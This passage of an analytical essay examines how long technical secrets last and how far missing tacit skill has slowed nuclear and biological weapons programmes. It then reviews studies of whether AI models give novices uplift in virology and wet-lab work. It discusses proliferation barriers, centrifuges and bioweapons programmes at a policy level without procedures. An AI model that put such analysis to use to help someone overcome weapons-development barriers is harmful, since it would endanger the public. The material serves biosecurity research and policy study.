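| Hydrogen bomb design | US government | Under 5 years for the Soviet Union; 28 for the public | Rival programmes, then publication | Yes |

Limiting a secret to a few people seems to protect it less than one might expect. Very few people knew GCHQ's secret, but the agency lost its lead within a decade. Thousands of Chinese potters knew how to make porcelain, and Europeans still took centuries to learn how. A small circle makes a leak less likely, which probably explains why the Chamberlens kept their secret for so long, but it doesn't stop an outsider from making the same discovery.

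In the three longest cases, outsiders could not work out the method from what they saw. They could not identify the clay by looking at a porcelain bowl, or learn about the pump by watching a ship burn. The Bulgars captured equipment for Greek fire but could not work out how to use it by examining it. Later chemists could have analysed a porcelain bowl or a jar of Greek fire in a few days, so the same secrets would be much harder to keep today.

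Outsiders also need the means to use what they find. The Soviet Union had bomb factories and excellent physicists, so keeping the hydrogen bomb secret delayed it only briefly. Morland's readers had neither, so the secret hardly mattered to them. When able outsiders had a strong motive, as the Soviet physicists and the Californian cryptographers did, the secret lasted only a few years, although the forceps are an awkward exception.

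Outsiders soon made GCHQ's discovery themselves, without knowing it was possible. This also counts a little against Wiener's view, but it is the only such case in the table, and the outsiders might have made the discovery even sooner with a hint.

### The secrets nobody has heard of

Lists of known secrets are incomplete in the same way as lists of lost technologies, and this makes secrecy look weaker than it is. Suppose a hundred secrets begin in the same year, twenty come out after an average of ten years, and the other eighty are still secret after fifty. Someone who could study only the twenty would conclude that secrets last about ten years, although most had lasted at least fifty.

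The same argument can be used to defend any belief about secrecy. Someone who thinks governments hold hundreds of perfect secrets can say that the lack of evidence is to be expected. That may be true of some secrets, but it doesn't help estimate how many there are. The secrets people do know about are biased in the opposite direction, toward those that lasted. Writers remember Greek fire because it stayed secret for centuries, while hardly anyone records a trade secret that a competitor copied within a month.

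Studying every secret in a group avoids these problems, provided the group is chosen without regard to how its secrets turned out. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the more than 11,000 patent applications that the American government ordered secret during the Second World War, roughly one in every 25 filed. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, among other fields. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so most of the inventions became visible whether or not secrecy had already failed. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear inventions.

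Gross searched other patents and publications for new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents and found that the terms seldom appeared there until after the war, which suggests that the orders kept most of the inventions out of public view. He also found that, even after the patents were released, later inventors were less likely to cite those that had been secret for a long time, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

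The result is the best general evidence available, but it covers five years at most. Wartime secrecy also applied to many outsiders who might have published the same ideas, and a German laboratory that rediscovered one would not have announced it in an American journal. Officials could lift an order early if they found the enemy had something similar.

Declassification records could show more about how long secrets last. For each secret, a researcher would need to know when the holder first had the technique, when an outsider first found it independently, and when it was disclosed. GCHQ's files supply all three dates for public-key cryptography. With the same dates for every secret that an agency created in a given year, including those it still holds, a researcher could calculate what share outsiders rediscover within ten or twenty years.

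The Patent and Trademark Office may already have much of the data such a study needs. When a second inventor applies for a patent on something already under a secrecy order, the office can see both applications, but neither inventor can see the other's. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for patents on using lasers to produce fusion, and officials told him the work was classified. Bernstein says the ideas already existed in the hydrogen bomb programme. The office could measure rediscovery directly by counting such cases, and could publish the count without describing the inventions.

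Comparing the files of several countries would also help. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union revealed their secret research on controlled fusion at a conference in Geneva in 1958, they found that they had been doing similar work and that each had kept many secrets its rivals already knew. Bernstein thinks the Americans learned more from the Russians than the Russians learned from them.

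Researchers will not learn much from archives about secrets like the Chamberlens', because families and firms never had to register them. Officials also cannot declassify a technique whose last holder died without writing it down.

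## How far missing skill has slowed weapons programmes

People who obtain the secret of a weapon may still lack the skill to use it. Several governments have been in this position, and their histories give some idea of how much missing skill slows a weapons programme. These governments were newcomers working from other people's documents, designs or equipment, and had not lost a skill they once had, but a country whose own experts had all died would be in much the same position.

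It is hard to separate delays caused by missing skill from those caused by other things a new programme lacks, such as fissile material, factories and money. A programme that takes ten years may have spent most of that time building factories.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a written description and a detailed diagram of the American bomb. The Soviets had other sources too. After the war, a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb.

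Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than relying on his own team's design. He asked for 70 people, and an official questioned why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote Khariton's later view that Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The physicists also knew little about industrial production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of it.

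The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, four years after Fuchs handed over his description. The American project had taken about three years. But Dennis points out that the Soviet Union also had to create a nuclear industry in those four years.

Producing the material and designing the weapon can go on at the same time, so the slower job decides the date of the first test. Suppose the material takes four years, and a shortage of skill stretches the weapon work from two years to three. The shortage adds expense and effort but does not delay the test. The Soviet case therefore shows that documents could not replace skill, but not how much time was lost for lack of it.

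Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to write a manual from memory after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946. In 1944 officials planned a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

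Some of this growth came from missing skill. The British scientists could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle, but they often did not know how to make the parts, because they had not worked on every aspect of the American project. They had also left the detailed experimental results behind and had to reproduce them.

Other causes of delay had little to do with skill. Government departments with different priorities were slow to release trained staff, and Britain had less money than the United States for producing fissile material. The team also departed from the American design because it thought one part of the procedure unsafe. In the last year, staff were still solving problems with both the weapon and the supply of material, so neither was clearly delaying the other.

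The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates.

| Programme | Start to first test | Years | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Detailed documents |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | About 9 | Very little, though Soviet experts trained its engineers in other areas |

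Britain had better access to experienced people than the Soviet Union or France, but its programme was slower than the Soviet one and no faster than the French one, so this access was not the main thing that decided speed. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while the British programme had to compete with government ministries for staff. The time each programme took therefore reflects resources at least as much as skill.

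### Livermore's failed tests

The Livermore laboratory better shows the effect of missing skill alone, because it did not have to build an industry or produce its own material. It opened in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected energy. Its first successful test was in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

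Dennis takes this as evidence that even well-trained people with full access to secret data can fail if they lack tacit knowledge. Few of Livermore's staff had designed a weapon before, and bad relations with Los Alamos made it hard for them to learn in person from those who had. But they had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and wanted to make completely different weapons using untried materials. Experienced designers might have failed at that too.

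Overseas programmes seem to have succeeded with their first tests, although most had much less information than Livermore. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against the strongest version of their argument. The overseas teams may have done better because they spent years preparing and had little material to waste. Livermore carried out its first test within seven months of opening, and could try again a few days later. Its failures were therefore partly due to haste and ambition, as well as inexperience. The two and a half years are a rough guide to how long a well-supplied group took to become competent, and a group content to copy an existing design might have needed less time.

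### Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan seems to have received even more direct help than the Soviet Union did. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan learned about uranium enrichment while working for the European consortium Urenco. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982.

If those reports are correct, Pakistan had both a proven design and some material, so it mostly had to learn to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that this took several years. An American official remarked that having a "cookbook design" does not mean you can make the cake on the first try. The delay did not stop Pakistan from becoming a nuclear power. The evidence comes mainly from intelligence officials and journalists, so nobody outside the programme can say exactly when each part of the work was finished.

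Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. The country often bought advanced weapons that its own forces could not operate, and it would have depended on Khan for the skills to assemble a bomb. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a bomb.

Khan worked in Pakistan's own programme, while Libya was only his customer. The two countries' different results suggest that foreign designs and equipment are useful mainly to a country that already has capable engineers. But Libya had other problems besides a shortage of skill. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the failed nuclear programmes of Libya and Iraq, found that scientists and officials who feared their dictators gave them unrealistic timetables and reports of progress, according to a collection of book reviews, *Roundtable, Volume IX,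 No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). A leader who receives such reports cannot tell which skills his programme lacks.

### What a paper design proves

In 1964 Livermore tested how far a country could get with published information alone. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had a background in weapons.

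The laboratory expected the Nth Country Experiment to last a year, but it ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025). Livermore's experts judged that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. In a State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told colleagues that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control.

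Three person-years is little compared with the more than 1,000 people working on British weapons in 1952. The result also suggests that Robert Oppenheimer's wartime estimate of about six theorists was reasonable, and that his main mistake was underestimating the other work. The young physicists had an easier task than his staff because they knew a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later research.

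The experiment is good evidence that a small team could produce a credible design from open sources. It is weaker evidence of what a small country could do, partly because of the people Livermore chose. James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the experiment's report, ranked all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have succeeded.

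The physicists also had help that a small country would not, including the use of Livermore's computers. They could describe an experiment in writing and experienced designers would calculate the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A real programme would have to carry out the experiments itself, which was much of the work of Khariton's staff. The managers insisted on written messages so that nobody could give anything away through their expressions, but the physicists still reported possible security leaks at the laboratory.

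The team did not have to build the bomb. Its design apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop tried to make it. The team assumed that its imaginary country had workshops, explosives plants and testing facilities. A typical estimate put the cost of a plant to produce the fissile material at $60 million in the money of the time, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year.

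Nautilus concludes from the experiment that the limit is access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. That is fair if know-how means the ability to design a bomb, but the experiment did not test the ability to make one. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think understanding much harder to pass on.

### Kemp on centrifuges

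The Nth Country Experiment left out the production of fissile material, which was once the largest obstacle. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this obstacle has mostly gone. He studied the history of uranium centrifuges and concluded that nearly any state could now develop basic ones without foreign help.

Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks access to technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machines had not changed much while ordinary engineering had improved everywhere.

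Iran's experience with centrifuges fits this account. Its engineers had centrifuges break because technicians had handled the parts with bare hands. The engineers lacked some tacit knowledge, but Carrigan estimates that this probably delayed them by only weeks.

Kemp says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. On this account, the limit was the government's ability to organise engineers rather than the engineers' individual skill. But the two are hard to separate, because engineers acquire tacit knowledge by trying things, admitting failures and comparing results, which they cannot do in an institution that punishes bad news.

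His evidence has two limits. He started from countries known to have had centrifuge programmes, so he may have missed small efforts that collapsed early and in secret. Most of those countries also never built a nuclear weapon, usually by choice, so their success with centrifuges does not show whether they could have done the rest of the work.

### The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes

*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* (Adalja, 2015) reviews a book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University disputes that biological weapons are easy to make. Many officials have concluded that they must be, because the equipment has ordinary civilian uses and is much easier to buy than fissile material, which is scarce and expensive. Ouagrham-Gormley rejects the usual assumption that acquiring materials and equipment is the decisive stage.

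Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its staff were leading civilian experts trained by specialists from an older weapons facility, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

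Bad management probably accounts for some of the American programme's two decades. According to Eden and colleagues, Ouagrham-Gormley also found that the programme had low priority, poor coordination and several reorganisations. The Soviet facility had trainers while the Americans started from nothing, so the comparison suggests that experienced teachers save a great deal of time, but it cannot show how much.

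Several of the veterans first told her that making such a weapon would be easy, and changed their minds only when she asked them to go through the stages one at a time and say who would have to do each. This makes it less likely that they wanted to stress how difficult their work had been, as the nuclear weapons designers might have.

Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the Soviet programme's own management problems to rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy, which led staff to concentrate on following the correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. Bad management made the programme wasteful, but it still produced biological agents by the ton because the state was willing to pay for the waste. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise finds that success depended on more than money,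 recipes and equipment.

Iraq had fewer people and less money. Its first biological weapons programme failed mainly because of poor management, and the government closed the institute responsible in the late 1970s amid accusations of fraud and poor results. A second programme began in the mid-1980s, and Iraq later admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the end of 1990.

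Ouagrham-Gormley says that only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even they had limited success. By her standard Iraq failed, and there is reason to doubt that its weapons would have worked well. But Iraq got well beyond research in about five years, so its case supports the view that a state with limited skill will be slow and produce poor results, but not that it will produce nothing.

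Secrecy within a programme can keep its members from acquiring skill. In her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes suffer most from this, because people who must hide their work cannot share what they learn. She finds the same problem in South Africa's small programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study that the Center for a New American Security published in 2011.

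*Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* calls the cult's biological programme a failure. The programme began in 1990 and led to several attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. The cult's chemical programme started about three years later and killed about twenty people in two attacks. Both programmes had the same leaders, money and secrecy, so these alone cannot explain the difference. The cult had an able, trained chemist but nobody with comparable experience in its biological programme, and the biological work was also harder to learn.

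Other failures came from the way the cult was run. Its leader could start and fund a project at once, but his followers were reluctant to tell him when something was not working. The leaders trusted only a small inner circle, which kept the work secret but also kept out people who might have corrected their mistakes. They spent money on fanciful schemes and moved to a new project when an old one failed. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a group that switches from one biological agent to another has to start learning almost from the beginning.

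Danzig and his colleagues do not find the cult's incompetence very reassuring, because its chemical programme also had many accidents and failures before it killed anybody.

### Delay or defeat

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is "not a show stopper" but a "show slower". A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He applies this to nations that have resources, time and a civil nuclear power programme, and that make nuclear weapons a priority. He cites North Korea to show how hard it is to stop such a state.

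The Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all fit this conclusion. Each had to work out skills that its documents or advisers could not supply, and each succeeded. Countries have also found a fairly reliable way to get the skill they lack. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in civil nuclear research, and brought them home, and that they rarely recruited foreigners for significant work. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory.

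Libya is harder to classify because it spent money on a bomb for years and did not get one. A defender of Dennis could say that Libya was never determined enough, but if every state that gives up counts as undetermined, no case could disprove the claim. A fair test would need to measure determination separately, for example by how much a government spent before anyone knew whether the programme would succeed.

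Dennis does not extend his conclusion to small groups, and it might not hold for them, because a state can usually survive a delay but a terrorist group may not. To use invented figures, if a state had a 2 per cent chance each year of abandoning its programme, and a group had a 25 per cent chance each year of being caught or falling apart, each year of delay would be far more likely to end the group's programme than the state's.

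| Years needed | State's chance of finishing | Group's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 56% |
| 6 | 89% | 18% |
| 10 | 82% | 6% |

If missing skill adds four years to a two-year project, the state will probably still succeed, but the group probably won't. The group also has fewer ways to shorten the delay, because it cannot openly hire a thousand people or send its members to foreign laboratories for training.

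The assumption about arrest may be too optimistic. Japanese police broke up Aum Shinrikyo only after its attack in Tokyo, about five years after its biological work began. A small group may also settle for a crude weapon that no army would want, which would take less skill to build. Selden, looking back on the Nth Country Experiment, thought a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Few groups have both. Too few have made a serious attempt for their failures to show how likely the next one is to fail.

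### What would settle the question

A better study would include every programme on which somebody spent serious money, not just those that produced a bomb. For each programme, a historian would record when the material was ready and when the weapon design was ready. Missing design skill may have delayed the programme if the material was ready first, but not if the design was. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not separate these cases with the records they had.

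Comparisons within one country would be particularly useful, because the money, industry and political system would be similar. The Soviet biological facility had experienced trainers. If historians could find another Soviet facility that did similar work at about the same time without them, the difference in how long the two took would be a fairly direct measure of how much time the trainers saved. Comparing new plants with old ones that made the same product would also help.

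The historical record contains too few small groups for such a comparison. Researchers could instead choose harmless laboratory tasks that demand similar practical skills, and randomly assign people to work either from written instructions alone or with an experienced teacher. The trial would need to last months, because many people who fail in the first few days would later succeed by trial and error. Some participants should work in teams that are forbidden to share results, so that researchers can separate the effects of secrecy from those of inexperience. The same method could test whether an AI system can replace the teacher.

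## Whether AI systems supply the missing skill

Weapons programmes that lacked skill mostly got it from experienced people or from years of trial and error. A beginner today can also ask an AI system, which is available at any hour and doesn't have to be recruited. Researchers measure the effect as uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than the same person would do with other sources. Most of their studies concern biology, where equipment is fairly easy to buy and skill is therefore more of the difficulty.

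Some researchers think AI is lowering the skill barrier. Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that the barrier was ever very high in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. In an earlier version, they wrote that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge.

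One of their main examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that people can put into words what makes such a project succeed. They also held dialogues with three AI models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding biological procedure. The Norwegian case shows that an amateur can learn difficult chemistry, but it is a single success, and it was in chemistry, where Aum Shinrikyo also did much better than in biology. The dialogues tested the quality of the advice but not whether a beginner could have carried it out.

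Others think that practical skill, materials and teamwork are still the main obstacles. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step", since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the weapon. *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, reports similar remarks by Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher. He says that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out, although he also thinks AI is making expertise less of a barrier.

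### What an adviser can put into words

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of tacit knowledge in mind. An AI system is most likely to help with what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could explain but have not. A model trained on a vast amount of text may supply a trick that the official instructions leave out, and it can prompt a beginner to describe what he has done so far. But it may be unable to supply a trick that nobody has written down, and the beginner may not mention the detail that matters. Someone who had put the laser's capacitor in the wrong place would probably not have thought to say where it was, though a photograph might have shown the mistake.

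Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, takes practice to acquire. An adviser can describe a good result and point out a mistake in a picture, but the learner still has to repeat the movement until it works.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community. A model could stand in for some of the specialists a small group lacks, so the group would need to recruit and trust fewer people. It would be harder for a model to replace colleagues who watch one another work and notice when something is wrong.

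Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the debate lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate how long each kind of laboratory skill takes to learn. The last column of the table is an inference about what advice in text and images could add.

| Skill | Time to learn | What an adviser could add |
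|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Correct errors that show in a photograph |
| Carrying out a long procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Plans, reminders and explanations |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Compare a picture or reading with known problems |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Suggest changes for the learner to test |
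| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Suggest possible causes, some of them wrong |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of experience gives little protection. They point to the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn laboratory work. But many of those students had teachers and an equipped laboratory, and Jia and colleagues based their time estimates on their own experience, not on a measured comparison.

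### Tests on a screen

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's best-known result, that the leading model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

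For each question, the person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. Ruling out colleagues was reasonable for measuring individual knowledge, but virologists at work can ask each other for help. The experts also had to answer from a description and couldn't look at the experiment or try something.

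The test is therefore good evidence that models know many things that textbooks leave out, but it gives no direct evidence about whether somebody could use the answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise says the test measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. That developer used only the text questions, leaving out 172 of the 279 because they need images. Its score therefore gives little evidence about visual judgement, which matters a great deal in laboratory work.

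Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could get useful answers from the models. They gave 57 people biological problems to solve on a computer, some with a choice of AI models and some with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had worked without AI.

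The models often did even better working alone, so beginners must sometimes have ignored good advice or failed to get it because they asked the wrong question. If people fail to benefit from some of a model's knowledge when they only have to choose an answer on a screen, they will probably fail to benefit from more of it when they also have to handle equipment.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a similar gain in planning. The Institute, a government body, asked non-experts to write a procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

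### The trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

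The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles, formed the core sequence. Staff taught safety but not technique, and did not say which materials to use. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so refusals were less of an obstacle than for an ordinary user.

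| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so chance had a large effect on the comparison. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

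Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked.

About 95 per cent of people with an expert adviser failed, which supports the view that manual skill is the obstacle. However, beginners got further with AI, and more of them might have finished with more time or a better model, so the barrier may be falling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading for mid-2025 models, since the interval makes a threefold or fourfold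 gain unlikely.

The trial was much harder than most forecasters expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 17 virologists, to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent. People who have a skill may forget how long they took to learn it, as the bioweapons veterans Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed seemed to have done.

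### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A low success rate does not prove that beginners failed because they were clumsy. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, which began with choosing components and a method, a step that participants could do entirely on a computer.

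Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several components and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used a combination and a method in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 41 per cent (12 of 29), not the 21 per cent (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

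The models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their employers, SecureBio and RAND, study this risk, and SecureBio staff helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. But anyone with access to the notebooks could check the count.

Even in the new analysis, a lack of practical skill may explain some of the failures, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41 per cent success rate may also be too high for beginners in general, since those who chose correctly may have been more able. Wrong advice from AI cannot explain why the internet group also did badly. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

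The cell-growing task gives a different reason to doubt that a lack of hands-on skill is the main obstacle. Experts had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group completed it without a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any AI model. Watching someone do a task may convey some of the somatic knowledge that a written answer leaves out.

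The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic about what novices can do with AI. It says that in its internal studies they "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or group sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from the AI. Heavier users may have succeeded more often because people who try harder both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used AI and whether they completed the cell-growing task.

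In an earlier pilot, untrained staff at Los Alamos had to make bacteria produce a harmless marker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Hong and colleagues note that the earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, too few to show whether AI changes that.

### What the developers report

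AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that Claude Opus 4 gave beginners notable help in planning how to acquire biological weapons. The finding contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. That decision is weak evidence on whether AI supplies laboratory skill, because the trials tested planning and a cautious company will tighten its safeguards before it is sure they are needed.

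Anthropic also tested biologists with doctorates on a planning exercise. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Even the best plans had flaws that made them unworkable.

Trained people may benefit more from AI advice than beginners, since they can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills. Zaobao reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of prohibited use that might have supported biological weapons research. The company said all the users were scientific researchers outside the United States, and that it had banned their accounts. This does not show that any of them meant to make a weapon, and the company's account is the only evidence. But it suggests that studies of complete beginners may miss some of the people whom AI advice would help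 most.

All these results come from developers testing their own models. The developers choose the tests and decide what to publish. They have a commercial reason to call their models safe, but they may also want them to look impressive.

### Laboratories that supply the hands

If machines did the practical work, a person with good advice might not need manual skill. PCR machines already automate the copying of DNA, and an automated laboratory runs many machines in sequence.

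*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a lab called AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

The person making the request needs much less skill, but other people still supply it. They built and restocked the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with some of the breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The system's experiments used only DNA and related molecules, without living cells or animals, and Turner notes that the researchers did not test whether a beginner could use it for dangerous work. The system shows that machines can take over part of the manual skill in a laboratory that experts have set up, but someone without such a laboratory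 would still need experts to set one up.

A contract laboratory, which carries out experiments for paying customers, supplies experienced staff as well as equipment. A customer could use the staff's somatic and collective knowledge without acquiring it. But the staff might recognise a dangerous order and refuse it. Splitting the work among several firms might hide its purpose, as the Byzantines hid Greek fire from their own workers, though the customer would then have to put the parts together.

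An automated laboratory with few staff would have fewer people to notice a suspicious request, so its owners would need other ways to check what customers ask for. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is so far no public evidence that an AI agent has carried out unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

### A trial that could settle the question

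A better trial would give beginners a complete task, from choosing and ordering materials to producing a finished result that judges could check. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. The organisers should use current models and repeat the trial with the same design as models improve.

One group would have AI and ordinary sources, and another would have only ordinary sources. A third group, with an experienced human teacher, would show how much of a teacher's help AI can replace. The organisers should also run the comparison with people who have some biological training, since AI may help them more.

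The number of participants depends on how often people succeed. For success rates *p* without AI and *q* with it, this formula gives the approximate number needed in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

number per group = 10.5 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

The table assumes that 5 per cent of people succeed without AI.

| Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
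|---|---|
| 7% | About 2,960 |
| 10% | About 580 |
| 15% | About 180 |
| 25% | About 60 |

A trial the size of Hong's could detect a fivefold gain but would probably miss a doubling. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 per cent of an AI group to finish if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models. If they are right, the new trial would need thousands of participants to detect the gain.

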